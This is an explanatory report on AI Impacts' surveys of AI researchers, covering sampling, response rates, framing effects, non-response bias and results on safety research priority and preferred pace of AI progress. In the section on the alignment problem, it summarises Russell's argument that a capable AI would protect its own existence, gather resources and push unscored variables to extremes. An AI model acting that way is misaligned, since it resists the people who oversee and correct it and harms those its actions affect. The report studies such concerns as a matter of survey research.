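# What AI Impacts' Surveys of AI Researchers Show About Safety Research, Pace and Regulation

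## What the surveys are and how they were run

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey of people who publish research in artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, runs it with outside collaborators and has published results from the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves. It ran another wave in 2024. In most of the questionnaire, respondents forecast when AI will be able to do particular tasks and jobs, when it will outdo people at all of them, and how good or bad its long-run effects will be for humanity.

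A few of the questions are about what should happen. In all three waves, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research relative to how much it does now. It defined AI safety research as AI-related research aimed primarily at minimizing the risks of AI systems, rather than improving their capabilities. In 2023 it also asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future.

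### AI Impacts and its reasons for asking

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. AI Impacts says it began as an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes by structured argument, then turned to risks from AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of highly advanced AI, houses the group. Grace is the lead researcher and has led every wave of the survey. Her background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology.

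AI Impacts wanted better evidence about AI's long-term effects than it could find. It describes public discussion of the subject as "highly fragmented and of limited credibility," and it writes for AI researchers, philanthropists and policymakers who have to act on some view anyway. Grace likes to compare AI forecasting with climate forecasting. When 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, interviewed Grace, it noted that of the two, only climate change had prompted hundreds of millions of dollars of prediction research.

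By 2016 many people had the impression that worry about AI risk had become mainstream among AI researchers, but the researchers who spoke up in public might have been a loud minority, or their worry might have been widely shared. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives this uncertainty as one reason to collect survey data. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace adds that any decision to rush or regulate a technology rests on guesses about the future, and that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people will often be better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. Grace still treats the resulting numbers as rough estimates.

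### What is in the questionnaire

The central forecasting term is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents are asked to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the first paper on the 2016 wave, explains that the team adapted the term from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required only that a machine do most professions about as well as a typical person.

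Besides HLMI, the 2023 questionnaire covered 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Respondents were told to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of choosing to. Other questions cover when specific occupations, and then all occupations, will become fully automatable, and whether AI that does its own research would cause an explosive speed-up in technology. Respondents are also asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." The median respondent in 2023 gave the "extremely bad" outcome 5%.

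The headline dates come out of a small calculation. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The team fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, which gives a function Fᵢ(t), the probability that person i assigns to the milestone's arriving by time t. The group forecast is the average of these curves:

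F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t)

The year with "a 50% chance" is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5. For HLMI, that year was 2061 in the 2016 wave, 2060 in the 2022 wave and 2047 in the 2023 wave. These figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the main paper on the two later waves.

These dates depend a good deal on how the team asks the question, even when its substance stays the same. To look for such framing effects, the team gave half the respondents a set of probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half a set of years and asked for the probabilities. The two versions should give the same curve, but in 2023 the answers from people who supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the answers from people who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. The team combines the two versions because neither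 has a better claim to be right.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is larger. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but of the full automation of labor only by 2116, although a machine that is better and cheaper at every task would seem to be better and cheaper at every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ. It may be a framing effect, but the questions also differ in other ways. Only the HLMI version included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the labor version came after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

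The questions about safety research and pace are simpler. Respondents pick a point on a five-step scale (the pace question also offers "other"), and the results are plain percentages. HLMI appears in neither question.

### The three published waves

| Wave | Survey open | Authors invited | People reached | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May 3 to June 28, 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 |
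| 2022 | June 12 to August 3, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 (a random half) | about 4,271 | 738 |
| 2023 | October 11 to 24, 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 |

Grace and John Salvatier ran the first wave with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, who were then at Oxford and Yale. They invited everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two large machine learning conferences.

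The second survey came six years later, in 2022. Zhang and other colleagues had surveyed a similar population in 2019, but they reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so most of their results cannot be compared directly with the ESPAI series. The 2022 survey used the original wording for almost all of its questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that the team invited only half of the eligible authors because it had split the list at random with another group that was running its own survey. People who had taken part in 2016 or 2019 received the same questions as before, so that the team could also track individuals' answers over time.

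The 2023 survey was far bigger because the team went from two venues to six and stopped sharing its list of researchers. It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the emails bounced or failed. A change in who is surveyed can look like a change of opinion, so Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two original conferences with the rest and found similar views. The differences they list are in forecasts, where the groups were about a quarter of a year apart on HLMI and about six years apart on full automation of labor. They also publicly preregistered the 2023 survey and its analysis, which makes it harder to choose a method after seeing the answers.

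### Who can end up in the sample

Machine learning researchers publish most of their work at conferences, where reviewers judge full papers much as journal reviewers do. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the most prestigious conferences. AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI topics and are slightly less prestigious. JMLR is the field's leading journal.

Researchers qualified for a survey if they had published at least one paper at one of these venues in the year before it. AI Impacts wrote to every qualifying researcher it could reach, with no further test of expertise, so the answers of a graduate student with a first paper count as much as those of the head of a laboratory. Many respondents were fairly new to their specialty. In 2023, they had spent a median of five years in the area of AI they knew best.

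This way of sampling has the advantage that nobody at AI Impacts decides who is an expert, but it excludes many people whose knowledge matters for policy. Lawyers, economists, regulators and other policy specialists do not normally publish at NeurIPS, and neither do most engineers, security staff and managers at AI companies. The sample also leaves out company researchers whose employers keep their results private, however advanced the work, and researchers who publish only at specialist conferences, such as those in computational linguistics. In the 2016 survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some in both.

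People who build and test AI systems are a sensible group to ask about when a machine might be able to fold laundry. They have less of an advantage on questions about what society should prioritize or which pace of development would be best for humanity, because those answers depend partly on politics, economics and values. Grace and colleagues caution that respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape AI's course.

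### One respondent's path through the 2023 survey

A researcher with a paper at ICLR in 2022, for example, would have received an email on October 10, 2023 announcing the survey, then an invitation with a private link on October 15. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and promised anonymity, but it didn't mention risk. This was deliberate, because an email about the dangers of AI might have attracted people who already worried about them and put off people who didn't. However, the invitation named AI Impacts, the University of Oxford, the University of Bonn and some of the organizers, and it linked to earlier waves of the survey, so a curious recipient could have worked out roughly what the questions would cover.

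The email also offers $50. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the team tested this offer a few days earlier on two random groups of 1,003 people, one with the offer and one without. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Depending on their country, recipients can take the money as a gift card or prepaid card, or give it to charity. Anyone who hasn't responded gets reminders on October 17, 20, 22 and 23, and the survey closes on October 24.

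The team estimated that the survey took a median of about 16 minutes, which was possible because each respondent saw only part of it. At each stage, the software randomly selected which question, or which version of a question, to show. Each respondent forecast four of the 39 tasks. Everyone was asked about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but only roughly half were asked about prioritizing safety research and about a quarter about pace. The team chose these fractions by considering how important each question was and how much a larger sample would add, according to the preprint version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

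Only 675 of the 2,778 respondents answered the pace question because nearly all of the others were never shown it. Those who saw it were chosen at random, so they should resemble those who did not, apart from chance. If the others had seen the question and skipped it, the 675 would be a self-selected group, perhaps the people with the strongest feelings about speeding AI up or slowing it down. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped one, about when AI will be able to replace AI researchers. The team also set aside 29 replies to the pace question from people who chose "other."

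Randomly assigning questions makes the results less precise because fewer people answer each one. If the respondents were a random draw from all the authors invited, the 95% margin of error for a share near one half would be about 1.96 × √(0.25/n). That is 3.8 percentage points with 675 answers, compared with 1.9 if all 2,778 respondents had answered. For the safety research question, which had 1,329 answers, the margin is 2.7 points. It was much wider in earlier waves, at about 6 points in 2022 with 263 answers and 7.6 points in 2016 with 167. These margins cover only random sampling error, not the possibility that people who ignored the email think differently from people who opened it.

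A second drawback is that most people who answered the question about safety research were never asked how fast they want AI to progress. AI Impacts describes nearly all the draws as independent of one another, which would mean that only about 320 people received and answered both questions.

### Publication and funding

The 2016 results appeared as a preprint in 2017. According to Grace, it was the 16th most discussed paper in the world that year. The peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) published the results in July 2018. AI Impacts posted the 2022 results on its website on August 4, 2022, the day after the survey closed. Newspapers and magazines covered them during the following year, and AI Impacts' list of that coverage includes a Bloomberg column titled "Regulating AI Will Be Essential. And Complicated." and a Vox article titled "The case for slowing down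 AI."

The team released a preprint on the 2023 wave in January 2024. JAIR published the final paper in October 2025, two years after the survey closed, and that version also reports the 2022 wave. Some figures differ slightly between versions. For instance, the 2022 forecast for HLMI was 2059 when AI Impacts first published it and became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. The anonymized answers and full list of questions are public, so outsiders can redo the analysis.

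Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two grantmakers that support work on risks from advanced AI, funded the research in the JAIR paper, and some critics suspect that this influenced the results. The FTX Future Fund had encouraged the 2022 wave and expected to pay for it, but FTX went bankrupt first. Much of the money raised for the survey went to the respondents, about 2,000 of whom received $50 each.

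## What researchers said about safety research and the pace of progress

In 2023, 70% of respondents said society should prioritize AI safety research more. They were much more divided on the pace of AI progress, with slightly more favoring faster progress than slower and about a quarter choosing the current speed.

### The safety-priority question

AI Impacts defined AI safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks, excluding safety gains that come from better capabilities. For example, work on a new translation model doesn't count if the model makes fewer dangerous mistakes only because it translates better.

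Respondents then saw some examples. These four appeared in every wave:

- making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness
- research on long-term existential risks from AI, such as human extinction
- formal verification for AI, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification
- policy research on how to maximize AI's public benefits

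AI Impacts asked researchers how much society should prioritize AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized." The five possible answers ran from "much less" to "much more."

The examples are so varied that someone who wanted more work on interpretability and thought extinction far-fetched could sincerely answer "more," and so could someone with the opposite view. The policy example doesn't fit the definition very well, since research on maximizing benefits is not mainly about minimizing risks. Respondents also worried about many different dangers, any of which could lead them to favor more safety research. Grace and colleagues had 1,345 of them rate eleven scenarios for the next thirty years. The spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86%, and 71% said the same of AI that worsens economic inequality.

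In 2023 the team tested whether the choice of examples affected the answers. Half of the respondents saw a fifth example, on methods to identify, measure and reduce bias in AI models. Bias is a more everyday concern than extinction, so this example might have won over people who didn't care for the other four. It made no detectable difference. The two groups' average answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations. Grace and colleagues got a p-value of .564, meaning that if the example had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 56% of the time. With roughly 665 people in each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.11 standard deviations, so the true effect is unlikely to be bigger than about a seventh of a step on the five-step scale.

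The team therefore pooled the two groups. But it tested only the effect of adding one example to a list of four. Everyone saw the example about existential risk, so the test doesn't show how people would have answered without it.

### A large rise by 2022, then little change

| Answer | 2016 (n = 167) | 2022 (n = 263) | 2023 (n = 1,329) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
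| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |
| **More or much more** | **49%** | **68%** | **70%** |

The 2016 and 2022 figures for the five answers come from AI Impacts, which originally gave the 2022 total as 69%. Grace and colleagues give 68%, probably because of rounding.

The samples were small in the first two waves, so some of the movement could be chance. At the shares in the bottom row of the table, the 95% margins of error are 7.6 points in 2016, 5.6 in 2022 and 2.5 in 2023. The margin on the difference between two waves is larger, because both figures are uncertain:

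- From 2016 to 2022 the share rose 19 points, and the margin on the change is √(7.6² + 5.6²), or about 9.4 points. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a rise that large.
- From 2022 to 2023 the share rose 2 points, with a margin of about 6.1. Support could have grown by 8 points or fallen by 4, and the survey could still have produced these figures.

The same is true of "much more" alone, which rose from 14% to 33%, well beyond its margin of about 8 points, and then to 34%. These margins, too, don't account for any bias from who chose to reply.

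The share of researchers answering "more" hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. From 2016 to 2022, "about the same" fell 18 points and "much more" rose 19. This could mean that about a fifth of the field moved two steps up the scale, or that about as many people moved from "about the same" to "more" as from "more" to "much more." Few researchers wanted safety research to have less or much less priority. Their share fell from 13% in 2016 to 8% in 2023, a drop within the margin of error.

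Somewhat surprisingly, the big rise in the share of researchers who wanted more safety research came before ChatGPT made AI a household topic. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, about four months after the 2022 survey closed. The share barely changed over the following year, even though two widely signed letters warned about AI's dangers, governments began to discuss regulation, and the researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier.

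### What the wording leaves open

Part of the explanation may be that respondents judged safety research against its current level, and that this level differed between waves. A researcher who always believes safety should get 10% of AI research funding would answer "much more" if it got 1%, perhaps "more" if it got 5%, and "about the same" if it got 10%. If society was paying more attention to safety in 2023 than in 2022, a steady 70% could mean that researchers wanted more safety research in absolute terms than before. AI Impacts didn't tell respondents what the current level was, so each had to use their own impression.

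AI Impacts also didn't say what would have to be given up under any of the answers. The resources for more safety research might come from new public money, from other sciences or from AI researchers who would otherwise be improving capabilities. That last option might have affected respondents personally. Support for more safety research would probably have been lower if the question had specified a tradeoff.

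Respondents could also have taken "society" to mean almost anyone. One might have wanted government science funders to give safety research more money, and another might have wanted AI companies to move staff onto safety teams, neither of which would require a new law.

Most researchers in the 2023 survey wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but 22% thought its priority was about right and 8% wanted it lowered. News coverage tends to leave out such details. Pillay (2024) wrote in TIME that researchers' views vary widely but "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research."

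### How the alignment problem compares with other problems

One set of questions did ask respondents to compare safety work with something else. The questions were about a 2014 argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

Russell starts from the idea that an advanced AI system is very good at finding actions that score well on some objective. The objective may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. A capable enough system will also tend to protect its own existence and gather resources, because both help with whatever task it has. If the objective depends on only k of the n things the system can influence, nothing in it keeps the remaining n − k at sensible levels, so the system will often push them to extremes. A delivery system scored only on speed, for instance, might ignore noise and road safety. Researchers call this the alignment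 problem, and Russell compares it to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

After reading a summary of the argument, respondents rated how important the problem was and, compared with other problems in AI, how valuable it was to work on today and how hard it was.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very important, or among the most important in the field | 58% | 54% |
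| Moderately important | 24% | 32% |
| Not important, or not a real problem | 18% | 14% |
| More or much more valuable to work on today | 27% | 31% |
| As valuable | 33% | 39% |
| Less or much less valuable | 40% | 30% |
| Harder or much harder | 57% | 57% |
| As hard | 29% | 30% |
| Easier or much easier | 14% | 13% |

About 1,300 people answered each of these questions in 2023. More than half called the problem at least very important, but they were evenly split on whether working on it was more or less valuable than working on other problems. The difference between 31% and 30% is far too small to be meaningful.

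These two views are compatible. A researcher who thinks HLMI is decades away can accept Russell's argument and still consider it too early to do useful work on the problem. A researcher who finds the problem unusually hard, as most respondents did, might expect to achieve more by spending a year on something else.

The answers are also compatible with the 70% who wanted more safety research. Those respondents were judging a whole range of research against its present priority, whereas the question about Russell's problem had them compare one topic within that range with every other problem in AI. The 70% is not evidence that AI researchers want alignment to come before the rest of their field's work, and fewer than a third said yes when AI Impacts asked something close to that.

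The share of respondents who thought the problem was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field rose from about a third in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. AI Impacts described the 2016 results as "broad support" for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. That was generous, since about two thirds of respondents that year thought the problem was less valuable to work on than others, but the description fits the later waves better.

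### Which pace of progress respondents preferred

AI Impacts asked respondents what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future," and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Answer | 2023 (n = 675) |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
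| Much slower | 4.8% |

The two faster options add up to 38.4% and the two slower ones to 34.7%, a lead of 3.7 points for faster. Both totals come from the same 675 people, so the margin of error on the lead is 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n), or about 6.4 points, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of respondents. Among all the researchers invited, the faster side could be ahead by up to about 10 points or the slower side by nearly 3, so the survey results don't establish which group is larger.

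Even within the sample, the lead is only about 25 people, and Grace and colleagues left out 29 others who had answered "other." Some of those 29 may have wanted a mixture that the scale could not record, such as fast progress in medicine and slow progress in systems that act on their own. If all 29 had leaned toward slower progress, the slower side would have come out narrowly ahead.

People on either side of the debate can find a majority in these answers, but citing only one of the two leaves out half of the result. Among AI researchers, 62% did not want AI to speed up, and 65% did not want it to slow down. The two majorities overlap because both include the 27% who chose "current speed".

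Some differences between the answers are too large to attribute to chance. More than three times as many respondents chose "much faster" as "much slower," a gap of 10.8 points with a margin of error of about 3.3. But "somewhat slower" was more popular than "somewhat faster" by 7.1 points, with a margin of error of about 5.5. Nearly all the respondents who wanted slower progress wanted it only somewhat slower, while a sizable minority of those who wanted faster progress wanted it much faster. Four in five respondents chose the current speed, somewhat slower or somewhat faster.

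It isn't obvious what respondents took "current speed" to mean. In the same survey, 60% said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. In a field that is already accelerating, keeping the current speed could mean making the same amount of progress each year as in 2023, or letting the acceleration continue, which would produce much more progress over five years.

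AI Impacts also told respondents to assume that all projects would change speed together. This removes a common objection to slowing down, which is that a careful company or country would fall behind a reckless one. Someone who answered "somewhat slower" might still oppose a slowdown that applied only to their own country. AI Impacts didn't say what would cause the change, so the slowdown need not be a deliberate one. Progress could also slow because investors lose interest or the science gets harder.

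Grace and colleagues describe the answers as the speeds that respondents "would prefer," which goes slightly beyond what the team asked. People usually prefer the future they feel most optimistic about, but concern for their own careers or for patients who need new treatments soon may also affect what they prefer.

AI Impacts did not ask about the pace of progress in 2016 or 2022, so the 2023 answers can't show whether researchers' views on it had changed.

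### Support for safety research without support for a slowdown

Many of the 2023 respondents must have wanted more safety research without wanting AI progress to slow down. The survey assigned these questions at random, so each percentage should hold, within its margin of error, for the respondents as a whole. If 70% wanted more safety research and only 34.7% favored slower progress, then at least 35% wanted more safety research but did not favor a slowdown. That is about half of everyone who wanted more safety research, and the true share is higher unless everyone who favored slower progress also wanted more safety research.

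Respondents could want more safety research without sharing the public's fears. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely," compared with 59% in 2022. Combined with the answers on safety research, this implies that at least a quarter of respondents wanted more safety research and also thought that misunderstanding explained much of the concern about AI. When AI Impacts asked in 2016 what people get wrong, one of the most common complaints was that people underestimate how far away human-level AI is.

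### The 2024 wave and a newer survey

All of these answers date from October 2023 or earlier. AI Impacts has since published the results of its 2024 wave in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." The short summary on the group's website gives no percentages for safety research or pace. The 2023 figures therefore may not reflect researchers' current opinion, and the word "unsafe" doesn't show that support for safety research has gone up.

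Opinion on pace may have changed since the 2023 wave, in which 35% chose slower progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But that result concerns work on the most advanced systems, whereas AI Impacts asked about AI progress worldwide, and its slowest option was "much slower" rather than a stop. A researcher could want the leading companies to hold back their largest models and still welcome quick progress in the rest of the field.

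## Who answered, and how much the wording matters

In 2023, 2,778 of the 18,459 researchers with working email addresses answered AI Impacts' survey, a response rate of 15%. The rate was 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022, so it has fallen with each published wave. The finding that 70% wanted more priority for safety research describes only the people who replied.

Whether a 15% response rate is low depends on the comparison. Grace and colleagues expected about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, based on Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26%. In the comments under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a forum post about the results, a critic writing as "lilly" noted that the medical journal *JAMA* asks for more than 60%.

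A more recent survey of AI researchers got a lower rate. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe emailing 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The team, at University College London, offered no payment, sent two reminders and kept the survey open for a month in the summer of 2024. Grace puts its response rate at 4%, while the team itself reports 7.6%. Grace counts only the 4,260 people in the final analysis, and the team counts everyone who started. The AI Impacts survey did better at every stage:

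| Stage | ESPAI, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted in the results | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The ESPAI column leaves out email addresses that failed. Including them would lower its percentages by little more than a point.

### How different the non-respondents would have to be

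A low response rate leaves room for bias but doesn't create it. If people's opinions have nothing to do with whether they reply, the 15% who do will resemble the rest, apart from chance. Non-response bias arises only when the two groups hold different views, and its size depends on how different they are:

P = r × p₁ + (1 − r) × p₂

With a response rate of 15% and 70% of respondents supporting more safety research, supporters would be a minority of all invited researchers only if support among non-respondents was below about 46% ((0.5 − 0.15 × 0.70)/0.85). That is at least 24 points lower than among respondents. With a response rate of 60%, non-respondents' support would have to be below 20%, which is why high response rates are reassuring.

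Another way to look at the threshold is to ask how much more often supporters would have to reply. If the field were really split down the middle, a 70% result would require 21% of supporters to answer the survey and only 9% of everyone else, a ratio of 2.3. The same calculation for the pace question gives smaller ratios:

| 2023 result | Ratio of response rates that would erase it |
|---|---|
| 70% wanted more safety research | 2.3 |
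| 65% did not want slower progress | 1.9 |
| 62% did not want faster progress | 1.6 |
| More wanted faster progress than slower | 1.1 |

Paul Christiano, who co-founded AI Impacts, argued in the comments on Grace's post that even a ratio of 2 in response rates would be surprising for a survey that described itself as about AI progress. The largest ratios between demographic groups were around 1.5. If supporters of safety research were 1.5 times as likely to reply as others, their true share would be about 61%, and if they were less likely to reply by the same factor, it would be about 78%. A ratio of 1.5 would not overturn the first three results, but a much smaller one could reverse the narrow lead for faster progress, which is within sampling error anyway.

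### The critics' case and Grace's replies

Several critics think that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective." Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and suspects that the people who replied were more junior or more eager to be heard. Mitchell also objects that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, an omission that a higher response rate would not have corrected.

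Refusals like Dietterich's would bias the results, because his came from an opinion about AI risk. In an FAQ that AI Impacts published on October 31, 2025, Grace argues that few people could have refused for that reason, because the invitation didn't mention risk. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished.

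These numbers limit how much such refusals could have skewed the results. If all 492 had stayed and none had wanted more safety research, the share in favor would have fallen from 70% to 59%. The 2022 survey is more vulnerable to this problem because only 73% of its respondents finished. If everyone who quit that year did so before reaching the question, and none would have answered "more" or "much more," the true share among respondents would have been 49% instead of 68%. It's very unlikely that the people who quit were so one-sided, but Grace's 95% applies only to 2023.

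Markus Anderljung, who had worked on the 2019 survey of a similar population, noticed that the 2022 survey prominently displayed the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is well known for its concern about AI. In the comments on *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022), he asked whether the logo had affected who took part. Stein-Perlman, who worked on the 2022 survey, replied that there were probably no data on this and that he could think of no good way to measure it.

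In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace describes an informal trial from that wave in which she sent invitations with various combinations of logos, or none. Each version drew replies from 8% to 9% of recipients before the later reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, since she was also changing other parts of the email. Even a careful experiment of this kind would have shown only how the logos affected the response rate. A logo might attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of skeptics, which would bias the answers without changing that rate. Comparing the answers people gave under each logo would be more informative.

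Grace also notes that AI Impacts was almost unknown in 2016, yet the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% both then and in 2023. This is good evidence that recognition didn't drive that result. It's less helpful for the safety-priority question, because support rose from 49% to 68% between 2016 and 2022, while the group was becoming better known. But selection could explain the whole rise only if supporters' likelihood of replying, relative to everyone else's, had more than doubled. Christiano argues more generally that non-response bias is less of a problem for comparisons over time.

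Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety were probably more likely to respond. A few even wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. To estimate how many of them there could be among the respondents, Grace uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal," which the survey described as a particular interest. If all of these people wanted more safety research, removing them would lower the overall share wanting more only from 70% to about 67%.

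The pace results are much more sensitive to the same test. If everyone with a particular interest wanted slower progress, the remaining respondents would favor faster over slower by about 43% to 27%. The survey may also be missing people who don't want progress to slow. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link to explain why, and twelve used it. Two said they declined partly because of the consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI. Someone who refuses for that reason probably doesn't want AI to slow down, but twelve people are far too few to estimate how common this is.

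#### Funders and small samples

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and journalist, attacks the 2022 wave in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She argues that AI Impacts' funders and staff share a bias. Much of the group's money came from organizations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Weiss-Blatt also quotes Grace's view that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity."

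Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. The team also spent about $100,000 on payments meant to reduce non-response bias, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted biased results. The answers are public, so outsiders can check the team's calculations even though they can't check its motives. Slightly more researchers favored faster progress than slower, a result that a team trying to alarm people would hardly have wanted. The more plausible risk is that the organizers' interests influenced which questions they asked.

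Weiss-Blatt also complains that only 149 and 162 people answered the two questions about extinction in 2022. The margin of error for 149 people is about 8 percentage points, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the small samples don't bias the answers. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the first question. A larger sample doesn't remove non-response bias, however, because the answers to every question come only from people who chose to take the survey.

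### The comparison with people who did not reply

AI Impacts tried to find out who was missing. In 2023 the team looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Grace and colleagues found that several groups were under-represented:

- People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common.
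- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited.

Mitchell was right that senior researchers were less likely to respond, but this seems to have made little difference to the results on risk. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. People in Asia were also underrepresented, which may have made the results less alarming. Respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner and gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe.

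In 2016, the team compared its respondents with 399 non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. Grace and colleagues noted that this rules out a large bias from those characteristics, but not from anything they didn't measure. Researchers with similar backgrounds can still disagree about AI, so the comparison can't show whether their views affected how likely they were to reply.

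In the published checks, Grace and colleagues compared groups' answers on when HLMI will arrive, how good or bad its effects will be and how likely extinction is, but not on safety priority or pace. A rough calculation suggests that the known imbalances matter little for safety priority. If a quarter of non-respondents worked in industry, about 15% of respondents did. Even a 20-point difference of opinion between industry and everyone else would then move the overall result by only about 2 points. That wouldn't overturn a 70% majority, though it could matter for the 3.7-point lead of faster over slower progress. Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, suggested weighting the answers to correct for who replied. The public data would be a starting point for doing this on both questions.

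Another published comparison that needs care is Grace and colleagues' split of respondents by how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. According to one table, 71% of those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little." If these figures were right, having too many people from the first group could make the survey greatly overstate researchers' concern.

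But the 71% is almost certainly a mistake. Another table in the same paper gives the first group's median as 5%, which is impossible if 71% of its members answered above 10%. Also, only 38% of all respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. The first table lists 41% as the share of the same group that gave extremely *good* outcomes more than a 10% chance, and the two figures look swapped. If so, the real comparison is 41% against 34%, a much smaller difference.

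Grace's strongest evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about AI's impacts. Their median probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it, so enthusiasts can't be responsible for the 5% median. This doesn't show how many committed skeptics stayed away, or whether the respondents who had thought little about AI's impacts also favored more safety research. Anyone could check the second question with the public data.

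### Framing effects in the forecasts

Even a representative group can give misleading answers if the wording of a question affects them. The largest known wording effect in the survey is the 69-year gap in 2023 between the forecast for all tasks (2047) and the forecast for all occupations (2116). The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, says the two dates make no sense together and would ignore the later one except to compare it with other waves.

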